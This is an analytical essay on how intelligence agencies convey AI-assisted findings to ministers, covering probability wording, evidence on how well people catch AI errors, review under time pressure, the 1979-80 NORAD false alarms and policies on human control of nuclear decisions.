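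A bare rating of high, moderate or low would not convey that. American analysts appear to choose "moderate" by default for most products, according to the paper released by ODNI, and a rating that rarely varies gives readers little information. The Norwegian officers whom Isaksen and McNaught interviewed commonly complained that they could not see how analysts arrived at their level of confidence.

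### A plain judgement first, with an annex on request

Hughes and colleagues recommend layered reporting, which partly addresses this loss of detail. The report itself stays plain, and readers who want more can ask for a technical annex.

For the ship, the top layer might read: "It is highly unlikely (10–20%) that this ship is carrying illicit parts. An automated tool flagged it, but nearly all such flags are false alarms. One independent source supports the suspicion. An inspection at its next port could settle the question." The annex would give the tool's version and settings, the test results, the calculation behind the estimate and the conditions in which nobody has tested the tool.

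Psychology offers some support for this order. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, applies fuzzy-trace theory, which describes how people draw meaning from complex information. The theory distinguishes the gist of a message, meaning its bottom line in context, from the verbatim details, and holds that experts should communicate both. Readers can easily misinterpret exact details out of context. For example, the ship tool's 95% detection rate is correct but misleads most readers until they learn how rare guilty ships are.

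A bottom line alone is not enough. Broniatowski notes that the US Senate criticised the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons for not explaining the details of the reporting behind it. Decision-makers often know policy well but lack the specialist knowledge to notice what an analysis has left out.

If readers must request the annex, the official in the exercise who knew too little about AI to decide would probably not know which details to ask for. A sensible rule would be to state in the main text any limitation that could change the decision, and leave only the supporting detail for the annex. An expert briefing also helps, because the briefer has read the annex and can bring up what matters.

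How much detail a reader needs also depends on the decision. One of the officers told Isaksen and McNaught that high-risk decisions increase the demand for insight and understanding, and they recommend varying the treatment of uncertainty to suit the problem and the time available. Some of the analysts were wary of yet another time-consuming process, but writing full annexes only for the findings a decision depends on would limit the extra work.

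### Words, numbers and pictures

Even a well-designed report fails if the minister misunderstands what it means by "highly unlikely". Most of the officers whom Isaksen and McNaught interviewed preferred words to numbers, but experiments suggest that words alone convey probability poorly.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight statements from American intelligence reports, each containing a phrase such as "very likely". One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the official table of phrases and numbers, a third could see the numbers by moving the mouse over the phrase, and a fourth saw the numbers in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". The participants then gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report writers meant.

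The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, for instance, the two ranges share 10 points out of a combined span of 19, so the overlap is 53%. The average overlap was 32% for words alone and 66% with numbers in brackets. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. The link probably did little because people don't bother to open it. In an earlier study of climate reports, participants opened the table only about one time in eight. A copy of the Yardstick elsewhere in a report may also go unread.

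Numerical ranges may convey probability clearly even without words such as "likely". *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read an invented intelligence assessment that followed NATO's scale. Those who saw numerical ranges, with or without the words, understood the intended probability significantly better than those who saw only words. In the words-only group, the typical estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely".

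Professionals also misread the official phrases. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets three charts of people who might belong to an insurgent group. Lines linked each person to the group, and participants estimated how likely each person was to be a member. On one chart, the lines were labelled with phrases, mostly from the British Yardstick. On the others, the lines varied in darkness or thickness. Nobody told the participants what the phrases or lines meant.

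| Measure | Words | Darkness | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How closely estimates followed the intended probability (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest estimates, in percentage points | 64 | 56 | 53 |
| Same answer when the item appeared again | 84% | 63% | 54% |

Words did better than line thickness on the first and last measures, but Dhami and colleagues found no significant difference between words and line darkness on any of the three measures. People differed widely with all three formats. Pictures need a key, because 19% of the participants took darker lines to mean a lower probability. Darkness and thickness are only two of many visual formats, so charts with labelled scales might do better.

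Participants misread "remote chance" the most. It means at most about 5% on the Yardstick, but the median participant took it to mean 30%, and answers ranged from 5% to 65%. The participants were not native English speakers, and many might have done better with the scale in front of them. Still, a flagged ship with no other evidence against it has a 0.9% chance of being guilty. If a briefing called that a "remote chance", a reader who took the phrase to mean 30% would overestimate the danger more than thirtyfold.

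Probability words can also hint at what to do. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports experiments in which such words conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the opposite. A 16% chance sounds like advice to leave the ship alone when it is called "highly unlikely", but more like a reason to inspect the ship when it is called "about one in six". Analysts are supposed to leave that choice to the minister, which is another reason to give the number.

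British analysts use phrases because of the usual objection that numbers look too precise. Adding a range to the phrase, as in "highly unlikely (10–20%)", largely meets that objection because the range is no more precise than the Yardstick's own definition. Readers who prefer words still get the phrase, and they can see what it means. There is fairly strong evidence for this format among members of the public, but nobody seems to have tested it on ministers.

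In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues varied whether a chatbot's answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, its sources or nothing. Confidence and source indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. A briefer may therefore do better to describe a few cases where the system was right and a few where it was wrong than to explain its confidence score. The cases would have to be typical, because one vivid failure could make a minister distrust a good system.

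AI can also change the meaning of a phrase when it drafts or summarises a report. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers that 19 language models gave for 11 probability expressions with combined results from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but generally gave them higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%.

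The models received each word on its own, without the Yardstick, so the gap might shrink if an agency included the official scale in the models' instructions. But a model that rewrites an old report containing "possible" using Yardstick phrases could make the threat look greater without adding any evidence. The analyst should therefore choose each probability phrase personally and check that the phrase and its range remain in the version the minister receives.

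## How well do people catch AI errors?

People catch many AI errors, but they miss enough that a reviewer's approval alone is fairly weak evidence that the AI is right. They also reject some good advice. In a recent experiment, future US Army officers switched to a wrong answer in about 8% of the rounds in which an AI recommended one, even though they could check the advice by looking at a picture. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when a chatbot gave them faulty suggestions. Most experiments use tasks far simpler than intelligence analysis, and few involve ministers or people in similar roles.

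### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt, leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an analyst passes on a chatbot's false claim about a cargo. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an analyst assumes a railhead is empty because the image model marked no tanks there.

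The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Both problems have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missiles killed three people. An automated aid made an error, and the military's established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of machines might therefore have helped with the Patriots but would have been the wrong advice on the Vincennes.

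### Experiments on security tasks

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could keep their answer or switch. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

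People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers in an estimated 20% of the rounds in which an AI advised them, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If so, a short briefing could teach a minister just enough about AI to trust it too much. But the researchers compared people with different backgrounds and did not teach anyone, so their result suggests this risk without establishing it.

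Switching was sometimes the right choice, because the advice was often correct. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing, and people who do little better than guessing have good reason to follow a well-tested adviser.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

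| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI recommended it (adjusted estimate) | 8% | 18% |
| Switched when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The 8% and 18% come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Both figures are adjusted for participants' practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The paper gives lower headline figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

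The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when they heard that the adviser was well tested, while the public hardly reacted. This is encouraging for expert briefings, since a large part of a briefer's job is explaining how well tested a system is. Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

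The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it almost certainly includes the rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

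*Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, 2026) provides better evidence of aversion to AI. Shereshevsky and his colleagues built a close copy of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

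The officials in the Turing exercise were similarly wary of AI. But a preference for human sources does not show that people can tell good AI advice from bad. A soldier who approves 60% of human recommendations and 50% of AI ones may still approve the bad AI recommendations and reject the good ones. Surveys of trust do not show whether people can tell the difference either. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) studies officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are closer to strategic decisions than cadets are. It examines what shapes their trust in AI but does not test whether they catch its mistakes.

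### Reviewing a chatbot's answer

A page of text is much harder to check than a label on an aircraft, because nine sentences may be right and the tenth wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that over-reliance is harder to measure with language models than with older tools, because the models produce complex text and have a wide range of uses.

Some of the best evidence on how well people catch language models' errors comes from medicine, where people also make high-stakes judgements from incomplete information. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group was given error-free suggestions, while the other was given suggestions containing deliberate, clinically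 significant errors. Those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Their medical knowledge and training on AI's weaknesses did not fully protect them from the errors.

People may also judge a model's work by how good it looks. *Efficiency with Rigor!* (2025) examined how researchers use language models to analyse material such as interviews. Most researchers judged the output by whether it seemed meaningful and well done, without examining the model's reasoning. Only those who knew the models' limitations valued detailed reasons, and even they preferred to look at the original data.

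### When a person makes the AI worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

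People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review used the same design and AI accuracy for three different tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues compare the results for two of them:

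| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People were good at recognising birds, so they could tell when the AI had misidentified one. But they were poor at spotting fake reviews, and often overruled the AI when it was right.

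The more accurate an AI is, the better a reviewer must be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones to improve on it. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but also overturns a share *s* of its right ones. Together they are right with probability *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, which is better than the AI alone only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. A reviewer who caught half of the errors and overturned a tenth of the right answers would reduce the accuracy from 90% to 86%.

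But the value of review depends on how accurate the AI is on the outputs under review, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. The ship-screening tool in the earlier example was right about 99% of all ships, but less than 1% of its flags were correct. Even a mediocre reviewer would improve on accepting every flag. Review is therefore most useful when an AI reports something rare and alarming, and such reports are also the most likely to lead to military action. The consequences of errors matter too. A commander might gladly accept a reviewer who delays ten sound operations to stop one disastrous one.

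The pooled results vary widely, and most of the experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision, which resembles most intelligence work. Vaccaro and colleagues think people and AI might do better if each did only the parts it does best. Only three of the experiments tried this, and the average gain was not statistically significant. In an intelligence agency, dividing the work this way could mean that the model counts vehicles while the analyst works out whether two reports come from the same source.

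### What helps reviewers?

**Deciding first.** People follow an AI's wrong advice less often if they must commit to an answer before seeing it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Participants in both aircraft experiments answered first, so those results may understate how often people follow wrong advice when they see it before answering. Readers of a finished report always see the conclusion first. A minister cannot form an independent view of a satellite image, but could decide before reading the report what evidence would justify sanctions.

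The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people catch AI errors. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. Explanations are therefore more likely to help with a translation than with a complex forecast. They may also leave out what influenced the model.

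In *Black Box Warfare*, soldiers given more detailed information were as willing to act on AI intelligence as on human intelligence, and explanations led them to evaluate it more thoughtfully. Greater willingness to act on AI intelligence is welcome if the soldiers had been unfairly dismissing a good system, but it is dangerous if the system is wrong and they approve a strike. Explanations made no significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

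Fitting the explanation to the person may be more promising. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language model gave users who trusted it little reasons for its answer, and gave users who trusted it a lot reasons against it. Users with very low or very high trust made the right decision 67.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% without the adjustment. A human briefer could similarly tell an enthusiastic minister mainly about the system's failures.

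**Showing uncertainty.** In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) reviewed research on trust and uncertainty for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They describe several encouraging studies, including one in which novices slowed down and thought more analytically when a system communicated its uncertainty properly. They conclude that people benefit most when a system also explains why it is uncertain. If an image model reports "low confidence because of snow" rather than just "62%", the analyst has something to investigate. But Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from showing the AI's confidence. Both findings can be true, because a few good displays may help even if most do not.

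Dreslin and Baweja also propose a study, because they think it is still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty information that large AI models produce. They planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories and show them examples of AI output, but had not begun when they published the plan in July 2025. The interviews would show which displays analysts prefer, and a later experiment would test whether the displays improve accuracy.

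Their review found that certifying an AI system can raise novices' trust in it, but may lower experts' trust if they see the certificate as superficial marketing. The accreditation scheme that Hughes and colleagues recommended might therefore reassure ministers more than it reassures the analysts who use the AI system every day.

The cadets' results suggest that training can help, but the doctors' results show that a 20-hour course is not enough to prevent harm from a chatbot's errors. The two groups differ too much to compare directly. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep users of AI sharp or to monitor how the tools affect them. A former senior military official thought the rush to deploy the models might be the reason.

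**Time and effort.** A classic review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are under mental strain. More time should help, but only if people use it to check. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Agencies could make checking easier by putting a link to the original intercept or photograph beside each AI finding. This would probably cost less than another training course, but readers would need clearance to open the link.

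*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, tested whether other AI models can warn people about a chatbot's mistakes. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Doctors in the control arm saw only this advice. Doctors in the other arm were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and for each case they saw a rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average judgement of three models from different families. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the control arm's, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

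The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The approach may also work less well in intelligence, where three models could all accept the same planted story. A critic model can itself be too trusting. *Trusting the Tool* studies this problem in language models that use scanning tools to check software. A warning light from other models is a good reason to look at the evidence again, but skipping that step because the light is green is hard to justify.

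### Does a required reviewer give false assurance?

Some critics think a mandatory human check can make matters worse. A report marked "reviewed by an analyst" looks safer than an unmarked one, so a commander may ask fewer questions about it. If the analyst only had time to read the text, the commander trusts the report more without any added evidence that it is right.

The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that last-minute human overrides are the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors in war, because time is short, information is incomplete and many decisions are irreversible. On this view, agencies should put more effort into designing and testing a system and rely less on someone overriding it at the last minute. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement may become a formality when AI produces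 recommendations faster than people can question them.

The reviewer may also take the blame for faults in the system or mistakes by the people who bought it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The American rule that intelligence staff remain accountable for what they conclude from AI could have this effect. An agency might deploy a poorly tested model, give each analyst two minutes per finding and then discipline an analyst who missed an error. The agency would learn little from the failure, and the next analyst would have the same model and time limit.

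These objections are strong against review as a formality, but weaker against a reviewer who has independent evidence, enough time and the authority to stop the decision. The cadets had a picture to compare with the AI's advice, and when that advice was wrong, they avoided switching to it about nine times out of ten. In the Chinese ship case, officials went back to the source material and the military called off the boarding. This was the kind of last-minute check that the Modern War Institute distrusts, and one success does not show that such checks are reliable, since the public rarely hears about the ones that fail.

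Access to evidence is probably the most important of the three conditions. A reviewer with a whole day and full authority still cannot catch a false claim about a cargo without seeing the manifest. The experiments provide little information about authority, because every participant made the final choice and nobody had to contradict a general. Agencies could reduce false assurance by replacing the word "reviewed" with a short statement of what the reviewer did, such as "checked 40 of 400 images; did not see the intercepts". This would also let agencies judge the reviewer more fairly afterwards.

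### From the laboratory to the minister's office

The experiments probably overstate how well people catch errors at work. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong at random, and half of the cases in the 2026 medical trial contained a planted error, whereas a good intelligence tool may be right hundreds of times in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Their own experiment measured only errors of commission, so it could not show how often reviewers fail to notice what the AI left out, such as an intercept that a triage tool ranked too low.

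Other differences favour real analysts, who usually have more than ten seconds, know their subject and can ask a colleague. People may also take more care when a mistake would matter. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users in the German-speaking world, participants said they often verified outputs of professional or personal importance but usually accepted answers to everyday questions. These are self-reports, though, and the analyst who asked about the Chinese ship was not asking an everyday question. Secrecy also makes review harder by limiting whom an analyst can consult and which sources a reviewer can open.

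It is unclear whether anyone has tested an expert briefing itself. The accuracy figure that the doctors received resembles one part of a briefing, but it came with the traffic light. An experiment that did not involve AI offers a closer comparison. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that statements about international affairs were true. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time.

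Before the officials made their estimates, Friedman gave a random group of them a text that took about two minutes to read. It explained that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better with more cautious estimates. He measured accuracy with Brier scores, which average the squared gap between each estimate and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The group that read the text scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others.

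A few minutes of the right information can improve officials' judgement, at least immediately afterwards, but the improvement was modest. Both groups' average scores were still worse than the 0.250 that someone would get by answering "50%" to every question. Friedman's surveys recorded quick intuitions, and he did not test whether the effect lasted or carried over to group decisions.

The officials were also too ready to believe what they read. Friedman gave some of them a statement, such as that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, and gave others the opposite statement. The average probabilities they assigned to the two versions should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. A minister who reads that a ship is carrying nuclear components may also be too ready to believe it. A briefer could counter this by asking what else the cargo might be.

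About 91% of the improvement came from officials becoming more cautious in their estimates, which helped because nearly all of them had been overconfident. With AI-enriched intelligence, a general warning could also make a minister doubt a correct finding.

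## Can review work when there are only minutes to decide?

The officials in Friedman's study took about two minutes to read the text that slightly improved their judgement. Some emergencies leave little more time than that for the whole decision. A mobile missile launcher can drive off before an aircraft arrives, and people need warning of a rocket early enough to reach a shelter.

American officials want AI to speed up battlefield decisions, partly in case of a war with China, and the Pentagon's AI strategy has the same aim. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) argues that AI could also help with defense, because without it analysts may be unable to process satellite and radar data quickly enough to spot a threat during a crisis.

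Faster analysis can also leave more time for checking. If software takes ten minutes to find a target that would have taken analysts six hours, a commander can spend twenty minutes on review and still be five and a half hours ahead. Review is much harder to fit in when the enemy's actions determine the deadline.

Whether to wait for a check depends on how likely the report is to be true and on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the report is true, *D* the harm that delay does if it is true, *F* the harm of acting on it if it is false, and *c* the share of false reports that a check would catch. Checking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*cF* is greater than *pD*. If a check catches 80% of false reports and the report is 50% likely to be true, checking is worthwhile when acting on a false report would do more than 1.25 times as much harm as delaying action on a true one.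 If the report is 90% likely to be true, acting on a false report would have to do more than 11.25 times as much harm.

So the advocates of speed are right about well-supported reports of brief threats. But nobody knows *p* for an unchecked AI finding. The harms are also unequal when the response is a strike, because a launcher that escapes today may reappear tomorrow, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building.

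Agahi puts the death toll of the strike on the Iranian school at more than 150 and cites the strike as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. The strike is stronger evidence for verifying intelligence than against using AI, since the failures that investigators reportedly found could have occurred without AI. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it.

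### How officers assessed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Nuclear warning is the oldest working example of review with only minutes to decide. During the Cold War, a Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine could have arrived sooner. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director, who wrote that the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

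US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the warning system after a series of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains that satellites looked for the heat of a rocket engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile. A fire or reflection that caused a false alarm from the satellites was unlikely to cause one from the radars too. Officers compared the data at four command posts: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attack; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and its backup in Maryland. If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts held a conference, which could go through three levels.

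| Conference | Who took part | How often, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine; 147 on possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | Never |

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into NORAD's live system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The deputy director for operations at the Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, described the response in a memo to President Carter, included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies, because some sensor data reached them directly without passing through NORAD's computers. NORAD's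 screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites showed no launches, though both were working. The officers rejected the warning in less than six minutes.

Accounts of that morning differ. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on increased alert, whereas the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown was trying to reassure the president, so his version may be the more flattering one. He acknowledged that fighters took off, along with the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

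Gates writes in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was a minute away from telephoning the president to report 2,200 incoming missiles when he learned in another call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates says this happened at three in the morning. But according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the November alarm began shortly before nine, so he may have confused it with one the following June.

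That alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. It gave that order less than two minutes after the alarm began, according to the timings in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

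Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and screens at different posts showed different attacks. A faulty 46-cent chip had been putting 2s where NORAD's messages should have contained zeros.

Ending the alarm took much longer than recognising that it was false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference largely to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off, and the plane took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. When the fault recurred on 6 June, NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after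 17 minutes.

The procedure was also used for real missile launches. In March 1980, Soviet forces launched several missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands during training. One missile's projected path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, joined the threat assessment conference within a minute. The conference ended after five minutes, once officers had determined that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom (1980) wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that officers might have avoided the conference, but that he had heard enough to think it prudent.

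### Would the same checks work for AI?

The American officers could review a warning in minutes because they already knew whom to call, what each conference was for and which sensors to look at. They also had plenty of practice, with nearly seven routine conferences a day.

On 26 September 1983, a newly installed Soviet warning system wrongly signalled that the United States had launched a small salvo of missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow and later said he had defied standard protocol, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only a handful of missiles, but another officer might have followed the protocol.

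The American record does not settle whether human checks are safe enough. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officers might have launched bombers, or worse, if the same alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Hart and Goldwater, by contrast, asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data, since the controllers had seemed confused even after identifying the June error.

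Intelligence reports are also harder to check than missile warnings. Officers at NORAD mainly needed to know whether missiles were coming, and the government had spent years building separate instruments to detect them. Radar cannot show what is in a ship's hold or whether a president intends to invade. The second source on those questions may be a diplomat or an informant, who cannot always answer within six minutes.

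AI could improve missile warning. Agahi describes software that compares a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, and other tools that look for faulty sensors. A fault-detection tool might have spotted the stray 2s in 1980. But the Pentagon also plans to use AI to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss. If officers see only the combined picture, they will no longer be able to check the sensors directly, which is how officers caught the errors in 1979 and 1980.

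Officers using a system with fewer false alarms would get less practice at rejecting them. People tend to check a machine less when it is usually right, so commands that adopt better software may need to run more drills with planted errors.

### What have governments promised about nuclear decisions?

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or stopping the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the steps that carry out a decision, such as sending the order and launching, to the warning and intelligence the president receives beforehand. If the commitment covered only execution, an AI's unchecked warning could go straight to the president, as long as people carried out the resulting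 order.

The review does not define "critical" or specify what the human must be able to do. An officer who reads out an AI's summary without access to the sensors is arguably in the loop, but could not have caught the 3 June error.

The review is also only executive policy, so a later administration can replace it without Congress. It is unclear whether the Trump administration still follows this wording. President Biden's 2024 framework on AI in national security forbade removing the human in similar language, but President Trump almost certainly rescinded that framework in June 2026. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment, which also covers "informing", in a 2022 paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That commitment is political, and no court could enforce it.

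American law is narrower. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the U.S. Congress' defence authorisation act for 2025, makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. That principle does not mention how those decisions are informed. The section also supports the considered use of AI in early warning networks, which inform such decisions, while urging care that AI does not put critical systems at risk. Congress does not appear to have repealed the section, but it is a statement of policy with no procedure or penalty.

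A draft of the 2027 act, which a Senate committee finished in June 2026, would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban would be stronger than a policy statement, but it would cover only the decision, not the warning that prompts it. The draft would not ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The act had not become law by early December.

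The Senate draft would also create a repository of AI failures and near misses. This could help with warning, because before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false messages from its computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen could only estimate that they occurred two or three times a year.

Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links the American law to this shared position. Neither government seems to have withdrawn from the understanding, but it is not a treaty, has no means of verification and does not mention the intelligence that leads to the decision. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, also not legally binding, on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control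 and communications. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments now need agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

### What can people prepare in advance?

Most of an expert briefing can be ready before the emergency. A command can test an AI tool on the cases it is likely to face, such as ships that change their names or tanks under snow, and plant some false reports among the true ones. The results can go on a single page listing when the tool fails. After the 1979 alarm, the Pentagon prohibited staff from connecting the test computer to the live system without advance coordination and warning, and NORAD later opened a separate test site. An AI tool needs the same separation so that nobody mistakes an exercise for a real report.

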